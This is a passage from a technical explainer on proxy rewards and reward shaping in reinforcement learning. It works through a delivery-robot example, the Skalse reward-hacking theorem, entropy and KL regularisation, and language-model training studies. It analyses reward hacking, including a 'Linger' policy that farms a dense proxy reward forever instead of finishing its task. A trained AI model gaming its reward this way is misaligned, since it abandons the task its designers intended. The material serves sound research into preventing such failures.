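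A potential-based proxy can reward the robot for every step it stays at the checkpoint without raising its return. With a potential of −1 at the checkpoint, staying earns 0.1 per step, but moving there earns −0.9, and the discounted reward for staying forever only cancels this out. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that the same holds for loops in general, where single steps may earn a positive reward but no policy can raise its return by going round. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to proxies that don't come from a potential. The online chapter *Reward Shaping* credits an earlier, similar result on safe transformations to Porteus in 1975.

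The potential doesn't have to be accurate. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets its potentials from a model that interprets images, and the order of the policies stays the same however inaccurate those potentials are. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the potential can even change during training, provided that the amount subtracted when the agent leaves a state exactly matches the amount added when it arrived. Bahrpeyma warns that this condition can fail when a program reuses stored experience. If the program updates the potential for the arrival but not for the departure, the two amounts no longer cancel.

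The end of an episode needs similar care. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that shaping subtracts each potential on the next step, but a finished episode has no next step. Suppose the checkpoint's potential is 20 and every episode stops after five steps. A robot still at the checkpoint then keeps 0.9⁵ × 20, or about 11.8. If the two rewards have equal weight, this is more than the 10 for delivering directly. The usual solution, from a 2017 paper by Grześ, is to give every final state a potential of 0, so that the last step subtracts the full 20.

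*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out a drawback of this solution. If only the goal carries a true reward, all episodes that miss the goal get the same total, however close they came. The paper's method therefore keeps non-zero potentials at the end of an episode, which gives up the guarantee but is meant to speed up learning.

Bonuses that don't come from a potential can also be made to cancel. Bahrpeyma describes Generalized Reward Matching, a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts every bonus, adjusted for discounting, before the episode ends. If the robot receives 2 for moving to the checkpoint, the method could subtract 2 / 0.9, or about 2.22, on the next step.

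### Proxies with the same best policy

A proxy can change the returns and still be harmless. One of the proxies in the previous section paid 10 for direct delivery and 1 for each step of staying:

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 10 | 10 |
| Detour | 9 | 0 |
| Linger | 0 | 9 |

The two rewards order Detour and Linger differently, but Direct has the highest return under both. Both reward vectors therefore lie in Direct's normal cone, and so does every blend of them. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that preserve the optimal policies, including some that are not potential-based shaping.

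This kind of safety depends on the environment. If roadworks closed the direct route, only Detour and Linger would remain, with blended returns of 9(1 − w) and 9w. At any weight above 1/2, the robot would then stay at the checkpoint forever. The shaping reward would still add 0 to both policies.

Ng and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. Apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based shaping is the only change that is safe without further assumptions about the decision process. Other proxies can fail. If a proxy gives different returns to different policies, some corner of the polytope has less than the highest proxy return. We can choose a true reward that makes this corner the unique best one, but by such a small margin that adding the proxy makes another corner better. A designer who knows something about the environment can safely use proxies that don't come from a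 potential, though Bahrpeyma notes that people sometimes misread the theorem as saying that every useful proxy must come from one.

Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping, another method by Forbes and colleagues that Bahrpeyma reviews, tries during training to keep the best policy the same with and without the bonus. It estimates how good each action is under the true reward and corrects the bonus wherever it would make a worse action look at least as good as the best one. The correction relies on the learner's own estimates, which may be poor for much of the training when the true reward is sparse.

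### Ties under a sparse reward

When reward is given only for success, different successful policies often have the same return. Without discounting, all policies that are certain to succeed tie, however long they take. Discounting lowers the return of longer routes, but routes of equal length still tie.

We can create a tie for the robot by raising the true reward for leaving the checkpoint from 10 to 100/9, or about 11.1. After one step of discounting, this is worth exactly 10. With the original proxy, the returns are:

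| Policy | True return | Proxy return | Blended return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct | 10 | 0 | 10 − 10w |
| Detour | 10 | 2 | 10 − 8w |
| Linger | 0 | 11 | 11w |

At w = 0, Direct and Detour are tied, so an exact solver could choose either one or any mixture of the two. Any positive weight makes Detour better than Direct without reducing true return. Detour stays optimal until 10 − 8w = 11w, so the proxy starts to reduce true return at w = 10/19, or about 0.53.

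Detour is the lexicographic solution. The term comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines the solution by repeated filtering. The first filter keeps the policies with the highest return under the first reward, and the second keeps whichever of these have the highest return under the second reward. The definition also allows a small tolerance at each stage, so a nearly optimal policy can pass the first filter.

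We can find this solution without choosing a weight. We can solve the linear program for the true reward, add the constraint that the true return equals its maximum, and then maximise the proxy return. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (2023) instead prunes the decision process using the first objective and then optimises the second on what remains. For the robot, pruning removes staying, because it delays a delivery. It keeps both actions at Start, and maximising the proxy return then leads to moving.

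### How small the weight has to be

Because a finite problem has finitely many corners, a small enough positive weight always gives the lexicographic solution. To find out how small, let T* be the highest true return, and let P_L be the highest proxy return among the policies that achieve it. Another corner, with returns T and P, can win only if

ρ(P − P_L) > T* − T.

A corner with P above P_L must have T below T*, because otherwise it would itself have been the lexicographic solution. The threshold is therefore

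ρ̄ = the minimum of (T* − T) / (P − P_L) over all corners with P > P_L.

If there are no such corners, every weight below 1 is safe. For the robot with the tie, Linger is the only such corner. Its ratio is (10 − 0) / (11 − 2) = 10/9, which corresponds to a weight of w = 10/19.

In linear programming, the same effect is called "exact regularization": if the extra term added to the objective is small enough, the solution is still optimal for the original problem. *Average-case thresholds for exact regularization of linear programs* (Friedlander, Kubal and colleagues, 2025) describes a formula for the threshold that goes back to Mangasarian and Meyer. For the robot, the threshold is the reciprocal of the rate at which the best proxy return rises as the true return is allowed to fall slightly below its maximum. Mixing a little Linger into Detour gains 0.9 units of proxy return for each unit of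 true return lost, so the threshold is 10/9. Friedlander and colleagues point out that nobody can determine the threshold without first solving the original problem. A designer who needs the proxy because the sparse reward is hard to optimise can't do that.

One reason the threshold can be tiny is a near-tie in true return. If the reward for leaving is 11.1 instead of 100/9, Detour has a true return of 9.99, and a proxy weight of about 0.5% is enough to select it over Direct. Near-ties become more likely as the number of decisions grows. Friedlander and colleagues consider an n-dimensional cube with a random reward direction, which corresponds to n unrelated two-way choices. The average gap between the best corner and the next best shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

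Crossing a threshold like this costs only 0.01, but a tiny threshold can also come with a large loss. If we bring the discount closer to 1 and adjust the reward for leaving to preserve the tie, Linger collects its proxy reward for longer:

| Discount | Linger's proxy return | First harmful weight | True return before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 11 | 53% | 10, then 0 |
| 0.99 | 101 | 9.2% | 10, then 0 |
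| 0.999 | 1,001 | 0.99% | 10, then 0 |

With no discounting and no time limit, staying gives infinite proxy return, so there is no positive threshold. The true return lost is never more than ρ times the proxy return gained, so the total proxy return available in an episode limits the loss.

Making the weight very small isn't reliable either. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) tested weighted sums on a planner that prioritized keeping clear of obstacles, then keeping the path short. One of the weights was too small to have much effect, and path lengths varied widely, much as they did when the planner ignored length. An exact solver would have acted on even the smallest preference, but this planner works by sampling and only approaches the optimum. *Lexicographic multi-objective linear programming using grossone methodology* (2018) warns that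 finding suitable weights can take a long time even for linear programs.

A weight below the threshold also ranks some policies differently than strict priority does. At w = 0.1, consider a mixture of 99% Detour and 1% Linger. Its true return is 9.9, so strict priority ranks it below Direct, but its blended return is 9.12, against 9 for Direct. For any smaller positive weight, the blend still ranks some mixture with even less Linger above Direct when strict priority ranks it below. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) gives a condition under which no single reward can represent preferences with strict priorities. The blend still finds the right best policy here because only finitely many corners are candidates for the best policy.

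### Tie-breakers in language models

Xu applies the idea of ties to language models that learn from a reward for correct answers. A correct answer earns the same reward whether it is free text or in a structured format, and whether the chain of reasoning is short or long. Xu calls small additional rewards "tie-breakers". A bonus for the right format can make the model switch to that format abruptly, and a length penalty favours the shortest of the equally accurate solutions.

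Xu's proof that some tiny change to the reward can break a tie formally supports this. The proof doesn't show that a particular bonus will separate the tied policies in the desired way or be small enough to leave everything else unchanged.

Xu's evidence that such ties matter comes partly from a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, which collected results for models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on mathematics problems rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that satisfied every instruction about format, length or language fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. Xu's explanation is that the training reward didn't depend on whether the model followed these instructions. That is plausible, but the results don't show that the model could have followed them without losing accuracy, as a tie would require.

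In another of Xu's examples, Aggarwal and Welleck give a model a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtract 0.0003 for each token (a word or part of a word) by which its reasoning misses a requested length. Even this small coefficient creates a trade-off between accuracy and length on problems that need long reasoning. Missing the target by about 3,300 tokens cancels the reward for a correct answer, and an extra 1,000 tokens beyond the target are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of being correct by at least 30 percentage points.

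The trained models learned to match the requested lengths and were more accurate than a baseline with a hard token limit. This shows that the penalty controls length better than a hard limit does, but not that it only broke ties between policies with equal true return. Length arguably belongs in the true reward anyway, because the user asked for a particular length.

Xu also counts the common penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities as a tie-breaker. Unlike a proxy reward, this penalty isn't linear in the visits, so it behaves differently. Friedlander and colleagues show that an entropy term, which rewards randomness, moves a solution away from a corner of a simplex at any positive weight, because the slope of entropy is infinite there. The penalty has the same property if the original model gives every action some probability. It favours the tied policy closest to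 the original model, but it always keeps some probability on worse actions.

### What the unhackability theorem rules out

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) contains a well-known theorem that seems to contradict all these examples. The paper calls two rewards hackable if, for some pair of policies, one has the higher proxy return and the other has the higher true return. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and increasing the proxy return can never lower the true return.

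The theorem covers finite decision processes in which every state is reachable. In these processes, two rewards are unhackable over all stationary policies, including randomised ones, only if they rank all policies identically or at least one gives every policy the same return.

This follows from the geometry of the occupancy polytope. Suppose we remove the part of each reward that contributes the same return under every policy, and the two remaining vectors are non-zero and point in different directions. Then some direction within the polytope raises one return and lowers the other. If we start from a policy that takes every action with positive probability, we can move a short distance in that direction and reach another achievable policy, which has a higher return than the first under one reward and a lower return under the other.

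The argument requires only that the set of policies include some policy that can be varied slightly in every direction without leaving the set, so it also applies to smaller sets. Skalse and colleagues show that it still applies when the set is limited to policies whose proxy return is within any fixed distance of the best, or to policies that are almost deterministic.

For finite sets of policies, by contrast, non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist. The robot's original true reward gives Direct, Detour and Linger returns of 10, 9 and 0, while the version with the larger reward for leaving gives 10, 10 and 0. The two rewards never rank any two of these three policies in opposite orders. But a mixture of 95% Direct and 5% Linger has a return of 9.5 under both rewards, which is higher than Detour's return under the original reward and lower than Detour's under the other.

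Potential-based shaping falls under the theorem's exception because it gives every policy the same return. The proxy that shares Direct as its best policy is hackable, since it ranks Linger above Detour, and so is the original proxy in the example with the tie. Neither lowers the true return at the weights given above, because those guarantees depend only on which policy comes first, while the theorem covers every comparison between policies. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable proxy is far from guaranteed to be hacked. A later definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, used in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), depends only on whether the proxy's best policy has a lower true return than some reference policy.

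The stricter definition does matter for a learner that hasn't reached the optimum. In the example with the tie at w = 0.1, a robot that switches from Direct to the mixture with 1% Linger raises its blended return from 9 to 9.12 but lowers its true return from 10 to 9.9. Exact optimisation would then move it to Detour and restore its true return to 10, but if training stops at the mixture, its true return stays at 9.9.

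## Why add a proxy at all if the exact optimum never gains from it?

For an exact solver, no proxy weight gives a higher true return than w = 0. Designers add dense rewards anyway, because real learners seldom find the optimal policy. The true return that a learner achieves is

(true return of the optimal policy for R_w) − (the learner's shortfall from that policy).

As w rises, the true return of the exact optimum never increases, but the learned policy's shortfall from it often shrinks, because a dense reward is easier to learn from. Up to the first harmful weight w*, the optimum's true return stays the same, so any reduction in the shortfall raises the achieved true return by the same amount. Beyond w*, the reduction has to make up for a drop in the optimum's true return. The achieved true return can therefore rise with w before it falls.

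### What a limited learner gets from the proxy

Suppose that roadworks close the delivery robot's direct route, and that the robot can wait at Start for no reward. Detour now has the highest true return, 9. Suppose also that the robot plans only one step ahead, so it compares only immediate rewards. With the true reward alone, waiting and moving both give zero immediate reward at Start. If the robot chooses between them with equal probability at every step, it reaches the checkpoint late and its true return is 8.18. If it breaks ties in favour of waiting, it never delivers.

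Any positive weight on the proxy makes moving better than waiting, because moving then earns 2w and waiting earns nothing. At the checkpoint, leaving earns 10(1 − w) and staying for one step earns w, so the robot leaves as long as w is below 10/11.

| Blend weight | True return, one-step planner | True return, exact planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 8.18 or 0 | 9 |
| 0 to 1/2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1/2 to 10/11 | 9 | 0 |
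| 10/11 to 1 | 0 | 0 |

The one-step planner needs the proxy more than the exact planner does. It also still works at higher proxy weights, because its calculation leaves out the proxy reward it could collect by staying put forever.

Learners that don't plan have to find a reward by chance before they can learn from it. Suppose a corridor has ten junctions, each with one correct turn and one wrong turn, and a wrong turn ends the episode. A learner that turns at random succeeds once in 1,024 episodes on average, and every episode before its first success earns 0. If the proxy rewards each correct turn, the learner can rule out one wrong turn after every failure, so it succeeds by the eleventh episode at the latest.

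A small number of samples can also hide differences between actions. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses the common method of collecting attempts, keeping the successful ones and training the policy to imitate them. In one example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the policy starts by choosing them equally often. Even with unlimited data, one round of imitation raises the success rate only from 50% to 50.005%, because both actions are almost equally common among the successes. With 200 tries of each action, the random error in the measured difference would be about five percentage points, five times the true difference.

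A proxy that separates the actions more sharply gives a stronger signal. Russo measures the strength of the signal in a state by its "action-influence", the squared ratio of the standard deviation of the actions' success rates to their mean. If training imitates attempts that succeed by the proxy's standard, then

(true gain with the proxy) / (true gain with the true reward) = √(proxy's influence / true reward's influence) × correlation,

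where the gain is the expected advantage of the new policy's actions in that state, and the correlation is between the actions' advantages under the two rewards. A proxy whose influence is four times as large doubles the signal, so it helps as long as the correlation is above one half.

Russo illustrates this with 100 actions that give random rewards between 0 and 1. One action averages 0.9 with little variation. The other 99 average 0.5, but their rewards are often close to 0 or 1. The proxy counts an attempt as a success if its reward exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.7, the good action succeeds 99% of the time and a typical volatile one about 37%. At 0.99, the good action succeeds only 1.5% of the time and the volatile one about 6%, so imitating the successes makes the policy worse. As the threshold rises, the improvement in true reward first grows well beyond what training on the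 true reward achieves, then turns negative. Raising the threshold makes the signal sharper but less faithful, the same trade-off as giving a proxy more weight, although the threshold isn't itself a blend weight.

### Choosing a reward to suit the learner

If the best training reward depends on the learner's limits, it makes sense to include the learner in the search for that reward. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) starts with a learning agent, a set of candidate rewards, a range of environments and a "fitness" score for the agent's whole history, which corresponds to the true return. It defines the optimal reward as the candidate that leads this agent to the highest expected fitness.

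One test of the idea used a task called Hungry-Thirsty, in which an agent lives on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness increases by 1 for each step it isn't hungry. Eating satisfies it for a single step, and it can't eat while thirsty. After it drinks, it becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 per step. Drinking doesn't directly increase fitness, but an agent that doesn't drink will soon be unable to eat.

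Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 rewards, which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The agents lived for 75,000 steps and used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. Agents rewarded only for not being hungry did very poorly. The best reward gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a thirst penalty of 0.04. All the rewards that outperformed the best one that ignored thirst included a penalty for thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties did well. With larger penalties, the agents spent less time thirsty but had lower fitness.

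This is the predicted rise and fall, but Singh and colleagues did not vary the penalty alone. For each penalty, they plotted the best reward with that penalty, whatever its other numbers were. Fitness also accumulates from the first step, so a reward that only speeds up learning still raises fitness.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, compare the best agent a designer can build within some computational limit using the true reward, the best within the same limit using any available reward, and the best with no limit. They argue that a different reward can close part of the gap between the limited and unlimited agents, and that this benefit disappears as the limit is lifted. By definition, an agent that maximises true return exactly cannot increase it by using a different reward.

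In the first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird can see the worm but plans only d steps ahead, and from some places it needs to plan 8 steps ahead. Its reward is a weighted sum of 1 for eating and a bonus for actions it hasn't taken recently in its current location. The bonus is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since it last took that action there.

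Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights at each planning depth. At depth 0 the bird acts at random whatever the reward, so the bonus made no difference. At depth 8 or more, the true reward alone was optimal. In between, the bonus led the bird to explore systematically until a worm came within range, and at some depths it helped as much as planning at least two steps further ahead.

A second experiment removed the limit on planning but hid the worm unless the bird was on top of it.

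| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- |
| Random actions | 6.0 |
| True reward only | 0.009 |
| Best weighted sum | 74.5 |
| Agent that tracks where the worm could be | 115.3 |

The best sum had a coefficient of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on the bonus, which is a proxy share of 87%. Somebody who judged the reward only by its exact optimum would think that share reckless. Because the bonus depends on the bird's history, the polytope describes this problem only if each state also records that history. Finding these coefficients took many simulated lifetimes. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed a method that instead adjusts the reward while the agent is learning.

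### A shorter horizon in exchange for bias

Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but the learner still has to work out the long-term consequences of its actions. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, give up the guarantee in order to shorten the problem. They start from a heuristic h(s), a guess at the best return available from each state, and choose a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The learner then trains with

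reward: r(s, a) + (1 − λ) γ E[h(s′)]
discount: λγ.

At λ = 1 this is the original problem. At λ = 0 the learner looks only one step ahead and uses the heuristic to estimate the value of everything after that. 1 − λ resembles a proxy weight, except that raising it also shortens the learner's horizon.

With the direct route open again, the true value of being at the robot's checkpoint is 10. If h has this value there and 0 after delivery, even λ = 0 gives the right decisions. Delivering is worth 10 from either place, while moving or staying is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. But suppose the heuristic puts the checkpoint at 12. At λ = 0, moving and staying are each worth 10.8, so the robot goes to the checkpoint and never leaves. For other values of λ, going there and staying forever is worth

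10.8(1 − λ) / (1 − 0.9λ),

which exceeds 10 when λ is below 4/9. The true return therefore jumps from 10 to 0 as λ falls past 4/9. Errors up to a point do no harm. Any guess below 11.1 leaves Direct optimal at every λ.

Cheng and colleagues prove that the true return a policy loses equals a regret plus a bias. The regret measures how far the policy falls short of optimal in the modified problem, and the bias is the return lost by solving that problem instead of the original one. Lowering λ makes the modified problem solvable with fewer samples, which tends to reduce the regret, but it also gives errors in the heuristic more influence. With a fixed amount of experience, the best λ can be well below 1.

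Adding a constant to the whole heuristic changes nothing, so what matters is how it ranks and spaces the states. In a ten-state corridor, Cheng and colleagues used the values of two poor policies as heuristics, one random and one short-sighted. The random policy had the lower return from the starting state, but its values rose in the same direction as the true ones. With λ = 0.5, they led the learner to the optimal policy, while the short-sighted policy's values did not. Cheng and colleagues recommend heuristics that err on the low side. A guess of 12 for the checkpoint fails their test because no action there is worth 12, even when the guess supplies the value of the next state.

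Cheng and colleagues then trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target, with a reward that was −1 everywhere except at the goal. Soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, did poorly on this reward with or without potential-based shaping. With the shortened horizon and a heuristic based on the distance to the target, it reached the best performance much sooner. Across their tests, shaping did worse than no proxy, which they attribute partly to the changed scale of the rewards. A proxy that doesn't make the optimal policy any worse can therefore still slow learning.

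On a simulated hopping robot that already had a dense reward, a λ of about 0.95 worked best, and performance dropped when λ rose above 0.98. The gains were minor on a running robot, and on a swimming one the method may have settled on a worse solution.

### Rewards that suit one learner and fail another

A proxy that makes up for one learner's limits may not suit another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, tested this on a version of Hungry-Thirsty with 200-step episodes. They gave each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst one of nine values between −1 and 1, and dropped reward functions that obviously favoured drinking over eating, which left 5,196. For each one, they trained ten Q-learning agents for 2,000 episodes and counted the steps without hunger. Then they changed one setting of the learner and ranked the reward functions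 again.

The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.11 between two learning rates and 0.04 to 0.12 between pairs of discounts, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 further runs, agents with a discount of 0.8 spent roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps without hunger, compared with 5,000 to 20,000 for agents with a discount of 0.99.

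Changing the discount also changes which policy is optimal, so some of the difference between results at different discounts may have nothing to do with learning. Changing the learning rate leaves the optimal policy the same, so comparing learning rates better isolates differences in learning. Averages of ten runs are noisy, and noise alone lowers a rank correlation, so the long reruns are stronger evidence than the correlations.

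Booth and colleagues also compared Q-learning with three deep learning algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN) on 107 rewards written by people. The only pair with a correlation above 0.2 was PPO and A2C, at 0.25. For both, the best of the 107 rewards was the sparse true reward, so shaping did not help them on this task.

The 107 rewards came from a study in which 30 people with reinforcement learning experience had an hour each to train the best agent they could. All the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97% of the participants shaped it. In 53% of cases, the final reward had the wrong optimal policy for at least some placements of food and water. Of the 22 participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easier layouts, 15 had discarded a reward that did clearly better with at least one standard algorithm.

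Most participants chose reward values by asking how good each condition was in itself. One gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for the reverse, and the optimal policy for that reward is to stand at the water and drink forever. This is Linger again, and it happens when the designer forgets that the agent can collect a small reward at every step.

### Partial credit in language models

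Designers who train language models face the same choice when an answer can be partly right. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse it for policy gradient methods, which raise the probability of outputs that score above the model's current average. In their simplest setting, the score that determines an output's probability grows at the rate

(current probability) × (reward − average reward).

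Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the rate is 0.01 × 1.44 for the best output and 0.3 × 1.24 for the mediocre one, which is about 26 times as high. The mediocre output soon takes up nearly all the probability. Learning then almost stops, because the average reward is close to 0.8 and the best output hardly ever appears.

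Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start. Wrongly giving the mediocre output a reward of −1 removes the delay, so they call this kind of error beneficial. An error is usually benign if it keeps the reward of a less than ideal output below the model's initial average reward, or if the model almost never produces that output. An error can be harmful if a poor output scores higher than the best one, or if a common but poor output gets a middling reward and causes the same kind of delay. The proofs assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a simple model.

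They also tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction the answer satisfied, and the other gave 1 only if it satisfied both. When one instruction was much easier than the other at the start, the model could learn only the easier one from partial credit but could learn both from the all-or-nothing reward. When the instructions were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. But partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed on some uneven pairs, so the starting probabilities alone don't determine which reward works.

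An answer that satisfies both instructions gets the maximum under either reward, so an exact solver would do equally well with both. The same is true in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained models to put two to eight removed paragraphs back in the right places in long documents. Training nevertheless worked better with the dense reward, which was the fraction of paragraphs in the correct position, than with the sparse one, which was given only for a perfect answer.

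Eight paragraphs have 40,320 possible orders, so a random guess is almost never perfect, but it places one paragraph correctly on average. The training method samples eight answers to the same prompt and updates the model using the differences between their rewards. If all eight answers earn 0, that prompt provides no training signal.

On a test of long-context skills, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored about the same with either reward, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M did much worse with the sparse one. Xiao and colleagues hypothesize that rare rewards made training unstable.

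### Setting the mix by scale

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, trained simulated robot arms on tasks such as opening a drawer. Their dense reward came from a model trained on videos of experts to estimate how much progress lies between two frames. They added α times a success signal of 0 or 1, and set α to ten times the largest dense reward in about the first 100 attempts. Because α scales with the proxy, changing the proxy's units doesn't alter the balance between the two rewards.

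The delivery robot's largest proxy reward is 2, so this rule would make a delivery worth 20 instead of 10. That corresponds to w = 1/3, the robot's first critical weight, where Direct and Detour tie and Linger scores far lower. The rule wouldn't stop every robot from lingering. At the discount of 0.99 that Liu and colleagues use, collecting the largest dense reward forever would be worth 100 times that reward, while a success would be worth only 10 times as much. Their proxy makes lingering less of a risk because it measures progress, so standing still should earn about nothing and going backwards should earn a negative reward.

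With both rewards, the arms succeeded almost every time on nine of ten tasks after 200,000 steps of practice, and the results weren't sensitive to α. When Liu and colleagues removed the success signal, the arms learned to complete parts of the tasks but no whole task in the same number of steps.

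## What happens to the jumps when training stops short of the exact optimum?

The blend weight w and the amount of training are easy to confuse, because increasing either one can lower the true return. The weight determines which policy is best for the training reward, and optimisation pressure is how far training has pushed towards that policy. The jumps described so far assume unlimited pressure, which no real learner has. Under limited pressure, the policy usually changes continuously with w, although the change can still be very steep.

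Karwowski and colleagues vary the optimization pressure by adding a bonus for randomness to the reward. With a very large bonus, the best policy is to act at random, and as the bonus shrinks to 0, the best policy approaches the exact optimum.

### A bonus for randomness turns the jump into a slope

The usual measure of randomness is entropy. For a choice between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is

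H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is 0 when the choice is certain and largest, at log 2, when the options are equally likely. A coefficient τ, called the temperature, sets how much the entropy counts.

Suppose the delivery robot always leaves the checkpoint, so its only choice is at Start. Detour's blended return exceeds Direct's by (9 − 7w) − (10 − 10w) = 3w − 1. If the robot picks Detour with probability p, it maximises

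10 − 10w + p(3w − 1) + τH(p).

Setting the derivative with respect to p to 0 gives 3w − 1 = τ log(p / (1 − p)), so

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(3w − 1)/τ)).

This is the logistic function of (3w − 1)/τ. At a temperature of 0.1, the probability of Detour is about 0.08 at w = 0.25, 0.5 at w = 1/3 and 0.88 at w = 0.40. Without the bonus, the probability would jump from 0 to 1 at w = 1/3.

The same calculation works for any one-off choice between two policies. If switching loses L units of true return and gains G units of proxy return, the new policy's lead in blended return is

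wG − (1 − w)L = w(L + G) − L.

The probability of the new policy rises from 10% to 90% as this lead goes from −2.2τ to 2.2τ (2.2 is the logarithm of 9). The lead grows by L + G per unit of w, so the transition has a width of

4.4τ / (L + G).

At Start, L is 1 and G is 2, so the transition runs from about w = 0.26 to w = 0.41. The formula also means that the same temperature smooths a large jump less than a small one.

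The robot's second jump is larger and less simple, because the robot faces the choice between leaving and staying again after every step at the checkpoint. If q is its probability of staying, solving for the best q gives

log q − 0.1 log(1 − q) = (2w − 1)/τ.

At a temperature of 0.1, the true return of a robot that has moved to the checkpoint falls from 90% to 10% of Detour's return of 9 as w rises from 0.47 to 0.52. This width of 0.05 is about twice what the one-off formula gives for L = G = 9. It is still proportional to the temperature, and it is a third of the width at Start.

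The equation implies that at w = 1/2, where leaving and staying tie, the robot stays with probability 0.84 at every temperature. This is because each extra step at the checkpoint earns another entropy bonus, while a delivery ends the episode and stops the bonuses. In tasks that end on success, an entropy bonus is therefore a small dense reward for not finishing.

With the bonus applied to both choices, the true returns are:

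| Blend weight | Exact optimum | Temperature 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 10 | 9.92 |
| 0.35 | 9 | 9.34 |
| 0.40 | 9 | 8.98 |
| 0.45 | 9 | 8.57 |
| 0.50 | 0 to 9 | 5.98 |
| 0.55 | 0 | below 0.01 |

A designer who tests weights of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 now sees the true return decline, whereas an exact solver would give 9 at all three. But the decline is gradual, so the designer has little reason to expect that nearly all the return will be gone at 0.55.

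The rule that true return never rises as the proxy's weight increases also changes. If the training reward is R_true + ρ R_proxy and the temperature τ stays fixed, the same proof shows only that true return plus τ times the policy's entropy never rises as ρ increases. True return alone can rise if the proxy makes the policy less random, which is one way a proxy can help a learner under limited optimization pressure.

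### What continuity guarantees and what it costs

Xu proves that an entropy bonus with temperature α removes the discontinuities that ties can cause. If no entry of the reward changes by more than d, the action probabilities in any state change by at most

d / (2α(1 − γ)),

measured in total variation distance, which for two actions is the change in the probability of either one. A map with a fixed limit of this kind on its rate of change is called Lipschitz continuous.

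The proof has two steps. First, the action values, which now include future entropy bonuses, change by at most d/(1 − γ), by the same argument as for ordinary optimal values. Second, the softmax function converts these values into probabilities, which multiplies the change by at most 1/(2α).

The guarantee can be very weak. Raising the robot's weight by 0.01 changes the reward for a delivery by 0.1. With a temperature of 0.1 and a discount of 0.9, the theorem allows the probabilities to change by up to 5, but no probability can change by more than 1. The actual change at Start, with leaving fixed, is at most 0.075. The theorem rules out a true discontinuity, but the probabilities can still change so steeply that nobody could distinguish the change from a jump.

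The price is that the policy is no longer optimal for the blended reward. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, start from a known bound on this loss that is proportional to the temperature. They then prove that the loss eventually shrinks much faster, roughly like e^(−Δ/τ), where Δ depends on the problem. For the robot's choice at Start, the loss in blended return is

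|3w − 1| / (1 + e^(|3w − 1|/τ)),

so Δ is |3w − 1|, which falls to 0 at the critical weight. Close to that weight, it takes a very low temperature to make the robot choose decisively. But the loss is never more than 0.28τ, or 0.028 at a temperature of 0.1, because the two options have almost the same blended return there.

In the table, the bonus lowers true return by 0.08 at w = 0.25, where the exact optimum is the best policy, and raises it by 0.34 at w = 0.35, where the exact optimum is already harmful. Xu warns that in language models the same randomness can blur the output, or leave a noticeable probability on flawed answers that score almost as well as good ones.

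### A penalty for moving away from a reference policy

The common penalty for moving a language model away from its original probabilities is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the new and the original probabilities. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that this penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus a term that favours actions the original model already found likely. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best policy for a single choice of output y:

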